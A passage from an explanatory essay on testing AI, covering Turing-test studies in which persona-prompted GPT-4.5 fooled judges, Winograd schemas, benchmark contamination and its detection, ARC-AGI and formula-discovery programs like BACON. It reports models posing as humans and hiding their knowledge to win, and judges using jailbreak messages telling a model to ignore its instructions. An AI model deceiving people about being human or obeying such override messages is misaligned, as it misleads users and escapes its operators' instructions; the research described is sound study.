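| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate. Without a persona, neither GPT-4.5 nor GPT-4o did significantly better than a program from the 1960s. But GPT-4o's score of 21% is not the best it could do. In Jones and Bergen's earlier two-player game, judges took it for a human 77% of the time when it had a persona. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the games differ.

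Judges mostly made small talk. They asked about daily life or personal details in 61% of rounds and about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in 50%. They tested knowledge or reasoning, as Turing's imaginary judge did with chess and arithmetic, in only 12%. When they explained their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as typing errors.

Judges rarely asked the questions that worked best. They did worst when they asked about the weather or human experiences, perhaps because the models had learned from a lot of writing about both. They did best when they typed something bizarre or used a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as an order to ignore everything it had been told. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges anyway. Judges also tended to be right when they decided a player was human because the player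 didn't know something any AI would know. Turing foresaw this problem with arithmetic, and it now extends to nearly every subject.

### Why a win rate of 73% is odd

Judges who can't tell a machine from a human have to guess, so the machine should win about half the time. GPT-4.5 with its persona won 73% of the time, which is too often for guessing to explain. If its judges had reversed every verdict, they would have been right 73% of the time. The conversations therefore contained information that distinguished the model from the people, but judges drew the wrong conclusion from it.

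One explanation is that judges compare each player with their own ideas of a human and an AI. In 2025 many people expected an AI to be polite, thorough and correct, so a real participant who answered carefully in full sentences could seem more like an AI than a model playing a bored teenager who wrote in lower case. Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude. If this explanation is right, the teenager persona could stop fooling judges once people learn to expect it.

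Strictly speaking, a machine that wins 73% of the time is distinguishable from a human. Jones and Bergen reply that people also differ in how human they seem, so if two people competed, one might regularly beat the other. This is a good reply, but GPT-4.5 had been told to play a carefully chosen character, an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, while the people were only being themselves. Jones and Bergen suggest that people might have done equally well if told to play the same character.

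The persona has also raised doubts about who deserves the credit. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. The next experiments gave some evidence on this, and on whether judges just needed more time.

### Longer games and different judges

Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 205 people from Prolific and made every game last 15 minutes. They used GPT-5 with the same persona because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59% of rounds, LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. The LLaMa result is the best measure of the effect of longer games, because the same model had been tested before with judges from the same website. Its win rate fell from 65% to 56%, a drop that could be due to chance. Longer games may help judges a little, but judges still could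 not reliably identify the human in 15 minutes.

In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran a three-player game in Finnish. They predicted that the machine would fail, because language models are trained on far less Finnish than English. They asked ChatGPT 5.2 to write its own persona prompt, and it proposed a young Finn who chats casually, forgets details and sometimes dodges questions. The games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, after which 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were undecided.

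This weakens the complaint that researchers have to invent the character, although they still told the model how long to make each answer so that it matched the human's. Finnish slang especially misled the judges. In 23 cases they named colloquial language as the sign of a human, and they were right in only two. But judges asked only about five questions each on average in the long games, and 36 judges are too few to rule out that Finns would spot the machine somewhat more often than chance.

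Machines have done worse in other versions of the test. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and the facts right but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), people classified 73% of spoken dialogues correctly. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), which used written group discussions, people identified the human conversation 61% of the time. In *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (2026), Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues tested 37 AI systems on six tasks, from conversation to describing pictures, with 1,916 human judges, and found that the gap between machines and people was closing.

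A judge who knows the person might be harder to fool. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) built a system to impersonate one of the team, using ten years of private messages. The judges were that author's friends and colleagues. When the system competed with the real author, 13 of 20 judges chose the author. When it competed with a friend who was also pretending to be the author, 7 of 10 chose the system. Neither result differs reliably from chance. The rules also barred the obvious way to catch an impostor, which is to ask personal questions unrelated to the set topic, such as what the judge had given the author for a birthday.

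Machines have so far been poor substitutes for human judges. The nine AI models that judged the spoken dialogues averaged 45%, and the best reached 63%. *AI chatbots are so good at pretending to be human* (Agarwal, 2026) describes another experiment, in which seven chatbots identified only three AI participants in 98 tests.

### Has a machine passed?

Turing's 1950 forecast, that average judges would be right at most 70% of the time after five minutes, has come true some 25 years late. Judges facing GPT-4.5 were right 27% of the time with its persona, and 64% even without it. Jones and Bergen did not run Turing's comparison game between a man and a woman. But a man pretending to be a woman would presumably beat a real woman less than half the time, so GPT-4.5 with its persona would probably have met that standard too. Turing's radio version also had lay judges and allowed tricks. People who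 now demand expert judges and longer games are demanding a harder test than the one in his forecast.

However, the 70% figure is a very weak standard. Prolific judges were right about ELIZA 73% of the time, so a program that rearranges the user's own words came within three points of meeting Turing's forecast. Turing's argument for the game relied on a much more searching conversation, like the oral exam in which each question about the sonnet follows from the last answer. In Jones and Bergen's five-minute rounds, a typical chat had eight messages, about four from each side, and most judges spent them on small talk. The judges won no prize for being right and could not practise with feedback. Turing expected that it would take at least a century for a machine to pass a test "with no questions barred".

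It is less clear how much expert judges would help. In 1991 computing experts could easily spot the programs that fooled lay judges. In Jones and Bergen's 2023 experiment, people who knew more about language models or had played more games were better at catching the models, but in the three-player games knowledge of language models made no consistent difference. Participants rated their own knowledge, though, and people who are familiar with chatbots may not have practice in exposing them. In the Finnish games, questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models worked better than questions about style. As of late 2026, a machine has passed the short test with ordinary judges, but no one has run the harder test, in which trained judges have several hours and a reward for catching the machine.

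A bet between Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor should lead to an imitation test. Under the rules quoted in *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, three judges will each spend two hours questioning a computer and two hours questioning each of three humans, for a total of 24 hours. Kurzweil's *A wager on the Turing test* sets the final session for 2029. Barnett (2020) posed the question on the forecasting site Metaculus in *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, and forecasters there have given the computer an 85% chance of passing in time.

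*Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, an AI research centre at the University of Cambridge, notes that AI researchers largely stopped using the imitation game as a formal benchmark years ago. Bergen now thinks the game increasingly measures how human a machine seems. To win, GPT-4.5 had to avoid showing most of its knowledge, so a judge who wanted to find out how much physics it understood would have needed a different test.

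## Written tests, and the problem of answers in the training data

In 2010 Hector Levesque, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, proposed replacing the imitation game with a written test with fixed answers, in which a machine gains nothing by hiding what it knows. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012), Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern objected that Turing's game depends on deception, since a machine that has no height or parents must invent them. They also thought that a machine in conversation could too easily dodge a question with a joke, as the Loebner Prize programs did, and that conversations were too hard to mark, since two people can read the same transcript and disagree.

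### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of almost identical sentences in which the same pronoun refers to different things. The best-known one starts with "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." The machine has to say what is too big, the trophy or the suitcase. People pick the trophy at once. If "small" replaces "big", the answer changes to the suitcase. The schemas are named after the computer scientist Terry Winograd, who published an early example in 1972.

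Changing the word is meant to defeat shortcuts. A program that always picks the first thing mentioned will be right about the big trophy and wrong about the small suitcase. The examiner uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random, so the program will score about 50%, no better than guessing. Counting which words tend to occur together shouldn't help much either, because trophies and suitcases can both be big. People use their knowledge that an object won't fit if it is too big or its container is too small. Levesque and colleagues argued that a machine would need such background knowledge too, and they were willing to say that a machine using it was thinking.

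They ruled out pairs that gave the answer away. In one, women stop taking pills because "they" are pregnant, or because "they" are carcinogenic. A program can solve this pair if it knows only that pills don't get pregnant. In another, a racecar overtakes a school bus because "it" is going so fast. Racecars and speed often occur together in text, so a program could guess the answer from that association, and they suggested replacing the racecar with a delivery truck. They called the remaining questions "Google-proof", provided that nobody had posted the answers on the web.

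For some years, programs did badly on Winograd schemas. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the only contest, held in 2016. The best of six programs got 58% on a preliminary set of 60 questions about pronouns. Three years later, a language model scored 90% on the original schemas.

Language models gave researchers a new way to answer the questions. A program can replace "it" with each candidate and use the model to calculate which sentence is more probable, the one ending "because the trophy is too big" or the one ending "because the suitcase is too big". By 2018 this method had correctly answered about 64% of a standard set of 273 questions. Extra training on similar questions raised the score much further. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, trained the model RoBERTa on more than 40,000 new questions that they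 had paid people online to write. RoBERTa then got 90.1% of the 273 questions right, while people scored between 92% and 97%.

### Cues and leaked questions

Sakaguchi and colleagues suspected that this score overstated the model's common sense. Earlier researchers had found that 13.5% of the original questions contained word associations that gave away the answer. In one, a tree falls through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" points to the roof, because people repair roofs much more often than trees.

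The new questions had subtler cues. In one, a monkey loves playing with some balls and ignores some blocks because he finds "them" exciting. "Loves" and "exciting" are both positive, so a program could match them without knowing anything about monkeys or toys. Sakaguchi and colleagues built a filter to remove such questions. They used RoBERTa to turn each question into a list of numbers, and trained 64 very simple programs to guess the answers from those numbers. They removed the questions these programs most often got right, and repeated the process until few easy ones remained.

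RoBERTa scored 79.1% on the remaining questions, and people scored 94%. Part of this gap probably comes from the filter, which removed questions using RoBERTa's own numbers and so may have left ones that were especially hard for RoBERTa. Later models closed much of the gap, and *WinoWhat* (2025) lists a score of 87.5% for GPT-4.

Better evidence of shortcuts came from questions with essential parts missing. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, cut the trophy question down to "because it is too large" and still asked for the answer. Nobody could work it out from those words, so a model without shortcuts should score about 50%. RoBERTa scored 65% on the original schemas when they were cut down like this, but only 53% on the filtered WinoGrande questions. Elazar and colleagues also tried giving credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right, which lowered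 RoBERTa's score on the original schemas from 90% to 79%. That drop is weak evidence of shortcuts, because a model that gets 90% of single questions right, with its mistakes scattered at random, would get both right in about 80% of pairs.

Some of the questions had also leaked into the training data. Emami, Trischler and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Dataset Overlap on Winograd-Style Tasks*, searched the text used to train RoBERTa and an older model, BERT. They found exact copies of schemas, and a page that invited readers to "check if you're as intelligent as a human" by answering one. The models were 3 to 10 percentage points more accurate on questions that were similar to a sentence in the training text. Leakage probably explains part of this difference, though these questions may also be easier because they describe more common situations.

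The exact copies didn't seem to help. A copy of "The man couldn't lift his son because he was so heavy" is as ambiguous as the question. But a sentence saying that Tom couldn't lift Melissa because *she* was so heavy shows that the heavy person is the one being lifted, even though the people are different. Emami and colleagues concluded that the models gained more from closely related sentences than from memorized questions. A search for copies of a test can therefore miss the text that helps a model most.

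The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted in a 2011 email to Ernest Davis, one of the test's designers, that engineers would find clever tricks for this one kind of question without solving the problem of understanding. Kocijan and colleagues, who include Davis and Morgenstern, agreed with him in 2022. They concluded that success on Winograd schemas doesn't establish common sense, let alone intelligence.

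### How answers get into the training data

The simplest way for test answers to enter the training data is as a verbatim copy. Researchers publish a benchmark on the web so that others can use it, and developers later collect the page with millions of others. Training on the copy makes the model more likely to produce the right answer after the question. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found an example in Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. At least 49.5% of the test questions in ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, were in the data for one stage of post-training. Olmo 3's developers had been reporting ZebraLogic scores, and have since corrected the mistake.

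Paraphrases are far more common. Spiesberger and colleagues looked for training examples that would teach a model to solve a test question even if the wording was completely different. They found at least one for every question in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of the harder problems in a benchmark from the programming contest site CodeForces. This is a broad definition of a duplicate. One MBPP exercise, which many programming students practise, is to turn a list that contains other lists into a single flat list. A student who had practised it wouldn't be cheating, but her answer would be poor evidence that she could solve an unfamiliar problem.

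Translations can leak answers in the same way, because a model trained in several languages can often apply what it learned in one to questions in another. Discussions of a test may leak even more, since they tend to explain the answer. Hundreds of articles about AI have quoted the sentence about the trophy, usually to point out what "it" refers to, so the solution probably appears many times in the training data of a model trained on the web today.

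Developers can also fit a model to a public test without training it on the questions. They may collect practice material that resembles the test, or build several versions of a model and release the one with the highest score. Suppose ten programs answer the 273 Winograd questions by tossing coins. Each has about a 5% chance of scoring above 55%, but the chance that at least one will is more than one in three. A developer who reported only the best score would seem to have made a little progress.

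To measure the effect of paraphrases, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning puzzles told as stories. The model's accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by as much on the other half, which it had not been trained on in any form. When they mixed in paraphrases at the rate they estimated for ordinary training data, about four in every 10,000 items, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 or 11 points.

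Olmo 3's score rose on unseen MuSR questions but stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles, which suggests that it had mainly learned how to do MuSR questions rather than how to reason better. This comparison is weak because the model scored only slightly better than chance on the detective puzzles to begin with. They may have been too hard to reveal a modest improvement.

### Searching the training data

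The usual check looks for n-grams, runs of n consecutive words, that a test question shares with the training data. GPT-3's developers, for example, looked for shared runs of 13 words. This finds verbatim copies but can miss reworded questions. The earlier question about a clock flying past at 60% of the speed of light was "How much time passes for you while it ticks off one hour?" In a textbook, the same problem might read "One hour goes by on a spaceship moving at 0.6c. How long is that on Earth?" The calculation and the answer are the same, but the two questions don't share three words in a row.

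Spiesberger and colleagues tried several developers' filters on the duplicates they had found. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces duplicates. Together, the filters removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP duplicates. Overlap checks can also produce false positives. For example, if a benchmark asks questions about Wikipedia passages, those passages will appear in any training set that includes Wikipedia, whether or not the questions do.

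Searching by meaning works better. Spiesberger and colleagues used a neural network to turn each text into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. They then used a language model to check whether the closest matches were duplicates. The model still missed 30% of one kind of CodeForces duplicate that people had identified, and the search covered only 1% of the text from Olmo 3's main stage of training. Both kinds of search also require access to the training data, which most commercial developers keep secret.

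### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to detect whether a benchmark was in a model's training data without access to that data. The questions in a benchmark file usually come in an arbitrary order, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should not systematically assign that order a higher probability than others. A model that was trained on the file may have learned the order, and will then assign it a higher probability than most shuffled versions.

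The examiner measures the probability that the model assigns to the whole file in its published order, and then does the same for a number of random shuffles. If there are m shuffles and k of them are more probable than the published order, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(m + 1).

The p-value is the chance that an uncontaminated model would rank the published order at least as high as the tested model did. Suppose the examiner makes 99 shuffles and the model ranks two of them above the published order, which therefore comes third out of 100. Without contamination, the published order would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it would finish in the top three only 3% of the time, giving p = 0.03. That is fairly good evidence that the model has seen the file.

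Even if the published order is more probable than all 99 shuffles, p can't go below 0.01, and reaching one in a million would take about a million shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore split the file into 50 pieces and compared the probability of each piece's published order with the average for its shuffles. They then used a standard statistical test to check whether the published order scored higher too consistently for luck to explain. This can give extremely small p-values with far less computing.

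To test the method, they trained a small model on data to which they had added ten sets of test questions. The method detected all seven sets that appeared ten or more times, but none of the three that appeared only once. In further trials, it became reliable when a set appeared about four times.

They then tested several public models and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions. But this was one of 38 comparisons, and with that many, luck alone would produce at least one p-value that low about 4% of the time. By contrast, *MEGAVERSE* (2023) used the same method on benchmarks in many languages and flagged every open model tested except one.

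A flag can be a false alarm if the order of the file isn't arbitrary, for example because the questions are numbered. Oren and colleagues guarded against this by also testing a model that couldn't have seen the benchmarks because it was trained only on medical papers. A clean result is harder to interpret, because the method detects only files that the model has seen in their published order. It would miss paraphrases, translations and blog posts about single questions. The examiner also needs the probabilities that the model assigns to text, which a chatbot's ordinary replies don't include.

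### Fresh and private questions

Another approach is to write a new test that closely matches the old one. A model that does well on the old questions because it has seen them should do worse on the new ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model.

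The comparison only works if the two tests are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues matched the number of steps in the solutions and the size of the answers. They showed people four old problems and one new one, and offered a reward for spotting the new one. People picked correctly 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones, so the new test was if anything slightly easier.

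The most affected models scored about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, and almost every version of several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on them. The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop. Even models with large drops could solve many of the new problems. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still got more than half of them right. Contamination had raised some scores on school arithmetic, but it was not the main reason for them.

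A model whose score doesn't drop on the new test may still have seen the old one. Zhang and colleagues think that the strongest models had learned enough arithmetic that seeing it didn't matter. Their evidence is that Mistral Large was the only model in its family without a drop, and its developers are unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. But because GSM1k matches GSM8K so closely, practice on GSM8K might raise scores on both, just as practice on half of a benchmark raised scores on the other half in the MuSR experiment. The drop would then understate how much practice had raised a model's GSM8K score.

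Once new questions are published, they can leak into training data too. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private at first, and promised to release it by June 2025 or when the best open models scored 95%. To test commercial models, they still had to send the questions to the companies that run them, so they held back a few other questions in case of a leak. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the questions for faults like those that Ansari and colleagues found in physics benchmarks. Some researchers instead use a program to put new numbers into each problem every time they test a model, which makes a memorized answer useless but leaves the method of solution the same.

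### ARC-AGI and Humanity's Last Exam

The AI researcher François Chollet designed ARC-AGI, a series of benchmarks, to test how well a system handles puzzles unlike any it has seen. In the first two versions, the system studies a few examples of coloured grids before and after some change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles need almost no knowledge of the world, and the organisers keep some of them private. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's contest solved 91.25% of the second version's private puzzles, up from 24% for the previous year's winner.

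The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and then win. The organisers tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game. The first scores for leading models were close to zero. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for GPT-5.5.

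By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. At a slightly different setting, it used fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, became the first model to reach 100%, according to TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026).

Both of these top scores depend on how the examiners connect the model to the game. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in the standard setup, where it could carry forward only the notes it wrote. It reached 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. The lower score may therefore reflect poor note-taking more than an inability to work out the rules.

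Memorized solutions can't explain either score if the games stayed private. Developers could still have trained the model on the public games or similar ones, which might have helped, as practice did with MuSR. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, calls the result meaningful progress but doesn't consider the model a general intelligence. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, which many real problems lack.

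Humanity's Last Exam takes almost the opposite approach. Its 2,500 questions require a great deal of knowledge across many fields. *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (Riemer and Peter, 2026) gives examples such as translating an ancient inscription from a Roman tombstone, or saying how many tendons a particular bone supports in a hummingbird. Each question has one clear answer that a quick web search shouldn't find.

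When the exam launched in early 2025, the best model scored 8.3%, while experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). By August 2026, the highest score listed by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis was 55.5%, for Claude Fable 5. The organisers have published the questions, so people can discuss them online, and a model trained later may find answers that a search in 2025 did not.

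### Why a rediscovery is harder to protect

Each of these defences depends on being able to write more questions. If GSM8K leaks into the training data, someone can write another thousand word problems. A test of rediscovering special relativity can't be replaced this way, because nobody can write another theory that is equally deep, equally well confirmed and absent from the web. The answer can't be kept private either, because Einstein published it in 1905.

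Leakage also does more damage to a test of discovery. The most affected models in the GSM8K comparison lost 8 points out of 100, and their remaining points still reflected some ability. A relativity test has essentially one answer, so a single leaked explanation could turn a failure into a pass.

A developer couldn't easily filter special relativity out of modern training data either. Besides textbooks and encyclopaedias, it appears in novels, film reviews and articles about satellite navigation, sometimes without the word "relativity". A story about an astronaut who comes home younger than her twin contains much of the idea that the machine is supposed to invent. If an ordinary language model produces the claim that moving clocks run slow, the examiner can't tell whether it derived the claim or repeated it from its training data. To run the test, researchers have to train a model only on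 text from before the discovery, or find a way to disguise or erase what a modern model has already learned.

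## Programs that rediscovered known laws from data

If a test has no set answer, the answer can't leak into the training data. One such test is the Lovelace test, which Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci proposed in *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (2001). They thought the imitation game encouraged programmers to write tricks, and a programmer who writes a trick knows exactly how it works.

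*The Lovelace 2.0 Test of Artificial Creativity and Intelligence* (Riedl, 2014) breaks the test into three conditions. The machine must produce something, such as a story. It must be able to repeat the process, which rules out a hardware fault. Its designer, or anyone with the designer's knowledge and resources, must be unable to explain how the machine produced the output.

The last condition is hard to apply because the result depends on what counts as an explanation. Riedl mentions the criticism that no machine can pass, since anyone able to build one could eventually work out how it produced its result. Language models seem to have the opposite problem. Their developers can record every calculation behind a sentence but usually can't give a useful account of why the model wrote it. No model can pass if that record counts as an explanation, but almost any sentence, however dull, is enough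 to pass if it doesn't. A machine that passed could also fail later without changing, because its makers had come to understand it better.

In Riedl's replacement test, a person asks a machine for a story or picture that meets certain conditions, and keeps adding conditions until the machine fails. His example is a story in which aliens abduct a boy, and a girl saves the world with the help of a talking cat. A referee rejects any request that would be unrealistic for an average person. This test is much easier to mark, but the referee would have to reject a request for a new theory of physics.

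A program can pass a rediscovery test even if its makers fully understand how it works, because the examiner only checks whether it reached the known law. The early programs that passed would have failed the Lovelace test, since anyone can work through their steps by hand.

### BACON

In the late 1970s Pat Langley, then at Carnegie Mellon University, wrote BACON, a program that looks for laws in tables of measurements. He developed several versions with Gary Bradshaw and the AI pioneer Herbert Simon. BACON had no training data through which the laws could have leaked into it.

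The simplest version of BACON uses three rules. If a quantity is the same in every row of the table, the program reports a law. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. Each ratio or product becomes a new column, and the program applies the rules again.

Kepler's third law relates a planet's average distance from the Sun, D, to its period, P, which is the time it takes to complete one orbit. The table below gives D in multiples of the Earth's distance and P in years. BACON would calculate the other three columns from those two.

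| Planet | D | P | P/D | P/D² | P²/D³ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 1.234 | 0.810 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 2.280 | 0.438 | 0.999 |

A planet's orbital period P rises with its distance D from the sun, so the program divides P by D. The ratio still rises with D, so the program divides by D again to get P/D². P/D² falls as P/D rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets P²/D³, which is almost the same for all three planets, as Kepler's third law says it should be.

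Jupiter's figure is 0.999 because the planet has about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, which Newton's theory predicts should lower the figure by about a thousandth. The programmers have to choose how much a value can vary and still count as constant. With a loose tolerance, a program would find Kepler's law but miss this effect, while with a very strict one it would reject the law.

Later versions handled more than two quantities. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* lists Kepler's third law and the ideal gas law among the program's results. For the gas law, the program first keeps the temperature and the amount of gas fixed, and finds that pressure times volume is constant. For one mole of gas, the constant is about 2,494 joules at 300 kelvin and 3,326 at 400. The program treats these constants as new data, finds that they rise with temperature, and divides each by its temperature to get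 8.31 in both cases. With two moles it gets 16.63, so it divides by the amount of gas as well.

BACON came closest to forming a new concept when it added a quantity that nobody had measured. Given the currents in several wires but no measurement that explained why they differed, a later version assigned each wire its own number, which was in effect its conductance.

### AM

Douglas Lenat wrote the program AM at Stanford in the mid-1970s to invent concepts in mathematics. It started with about a hundred simple ideas, such as sets and lists, and about 250 rules of thumb for altering ideas and judging which were interesting. One rule was to look at extreme cases. Applying it to how many divisors numbers have leads to those with only two, the primes. Lenat credited AM with reaching the natural numbers, multiplication and primes, and with conjecturing that every whole number above one is a product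 of primes in only one way.

In 1984 Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna objected that Lenat's written account of AM didn't match the program closely enough, so readers couldn't tell which discoveries came from general rules and which from code that Lenat had written for a particular step. The same year, Lenat and John Seely Brown argued that AM owed part of its success to its notation, which people had designed. AM stored its ideas as short programs in the language Lisp, and a small change to a mathematical definition in Lisp often gives another meaningful definition.

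### The choice of variables

Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992), in *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, made a broader objection of this kind, using BACON as a main example. They argued that AI researchers often prepared the data by hand and so skipped the part of thinking that makes sense of a confusing situation. Kepler had many kinds of data and many ways of interpreting them, while BACON's programmers already knew from his work which two columns mattered.

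People had to supply BACON.3's list of variables, although the program could discover that some were irrelevant and ignore them. Kepler might have listed each planet's brightness, colour or apparent size, and he had once believed that the five regular solids, such as the cube, determined the spacing of the orbits. A table with 20 columns has 190 pairs to compare, even before the program forms any ratios.

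The column for D contains an even bigger hint. It lists distances from the Sun, which an astronomer who believed that the planets circled the Earth would have had little reason to include. By including them, BACON's programmers gave the program Copernicus's theory before it started.

Chalmers and colleagues argued that a separate program couldn't choose the variables and pass them to BACON, because that choice can't be separated from the rest of thinking. Kepler's work on Mars supports them. His best theory with a circular orbit disagreed with the observations by up to eight arcminutes, about a quarter of the Moon's apparent width. He trusted the observations and gave up the circle, so a failed calculation changed how he interpreted the data.

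Simon had largely set out his answer before 1992. He thought scientific discovery was ordinary problem solving, a search guided by rules of thumb, and that researchers could model its parts separately. BACON modelled the search for a formula. KEKADA, a program he wrote with Deepak Kulkarni, chose experiments and followed up surprising results, as the biochemist Hans Krebs had done when he discovered how the body makes urea.

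*Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, by Yulin Qin and Simon, describes an experiment in which 14 people got Kepler's figures without being told what the numbers represented. Four found the law and a fifth came very close, using rules of thumb similar to BACON's.

This is good evidence that BACON searches for formulas somewhat as people do, but it also suggests that the search was the easier part of Kepler's work. Four ordinary participants found in a laboratory what Kepler did not find until 1618, nine years after he published his first two laws, and the main difference was that they had the right table.

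### Symbolic regression

Programs that search for formulas in data, a method called symbolic regression, are now much more powerful. The user supplies columns of numbers and a list of operations, such as addition and sine. A typical program generates many formulas, keeps those that best predict one column from the others, and alters or combines them to make new ones. It also favours short formulas, because a long enough formula can fit any table, including its errors.

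In 2020 Silviu-Marian Udrescu and Max Tegmark tested their program AI Feynman on 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. It found all 100, while the best earlier program they tried found 71. AI Feynman looks for ways to make the problem smaller. For the gravitational force between two objects, the input data has nine columns: the gravitational constant, two masses and six coordinates. The program trains a neural network on the data and uses it to find that moving both objects by the same amount leaves the force unchanged. It can then replace the six coordinates with three differences.

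AI Feynman was not trained on physics texts, so it couldn't recall the equations. A language model could, so researchers now test language models on invented laws. But Udrescu and Tegmark calculated each data table from the equation AI Feynman had to find, so the table included every variable the program needed.

In 2023, Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a neural network on 30 years of real data on the movements of the Sun, planets and large moons, then used symbolic regression to find a formula for the forces it had learned. The formula was equivalent to Newton's law of gravitation, and the network had also inferred the masses. However, as Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Lemos's team had built Newton's laws of motion into the network. The program could search for a force law because it already had the rules for how forces affect motion. Building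 in those rules would invalidate a relativity test, since special relativity changes the laws of motion.

### A model trained on orbits

Vafa and colleagues tested what a model would learn without built-in physics. They used Newton's laws to simulate 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and recorded the positions every week or every six months. They divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 intervals and made each interval a token. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the kind of neural network used in most language models, to predict the next token. It learned from 20 billion tokens of positions and no text.

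The model predicted orbits very well. One step ahead, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

Kepler could also predict orbits, without knowing about gravity. To find out whether the model had learned Newton's physics, Vafa and colleagues trained it a little more on a new task, predicting the force on a planet. They reasoned that if it had, it should need only a few examples. For our solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and its predictions for the other points were poor.

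In a larger experiment, the researchers trained the model on the strength of the gravitational force in about 9,000 simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression to find a formula for its predictions in other systems. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, and r is the distance between them. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, all wrong. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which omits the distance and gives practically the same force for every planet, because the simulated planets had at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass.

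Vafa and colleagues have good evidence that the model lacked the right law of gravity. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from all five samples when they applied it to a simple program that had the true masses, positions and velocities. The evidence is much weaker for their suggestion that the model had a different law for each group of solar systems. The five samples were random selections from the same test set, and symbolic regression may return a different odd formula each time if no simple formula fits the predictions.

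Their experiments with the board game Othello suggest how a model can predict well and still fail in this way. They trained models further to reconstruct the board from a list of moves, and the models often produced a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the correct one. The models had learned enough about the board to predict a legal move, which was all their original training required.

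Vafa and colleagues also tested three commercial language models, including OpenAI's o3. Each received a planet's coordinates at 450 points and the force at ten of them, without being told that these ten values were forces. The models mostly predicted the remaining values badly, although they must have learned Newton's law from their training data. BACON's rules would find the pattern in two steps if someone supplied a column for distance. The force F falls as the distance r rises, so the program multiplies them. Fr still falls as r rises, so the program multiplies by r again and finds that Fr² is constant. The language models had to calculate the distance from the coordinates without being told to. This small test of models from 2025 is weak evidence about current ones.

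### Why the model missed the law

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to the tokens. At the start of training, the model has no information that step 3,000 is next to step 3,001. They found that even the fully trained model had only a rough internal map of space, which would make it hard to calculate distances, let alone 1/r². They trained new models on ordinary numbers instead, and added small random errors to the positions to make the models less sensitive to their own prediction errors. These models predicted simulated orbits better than models that used tokens.

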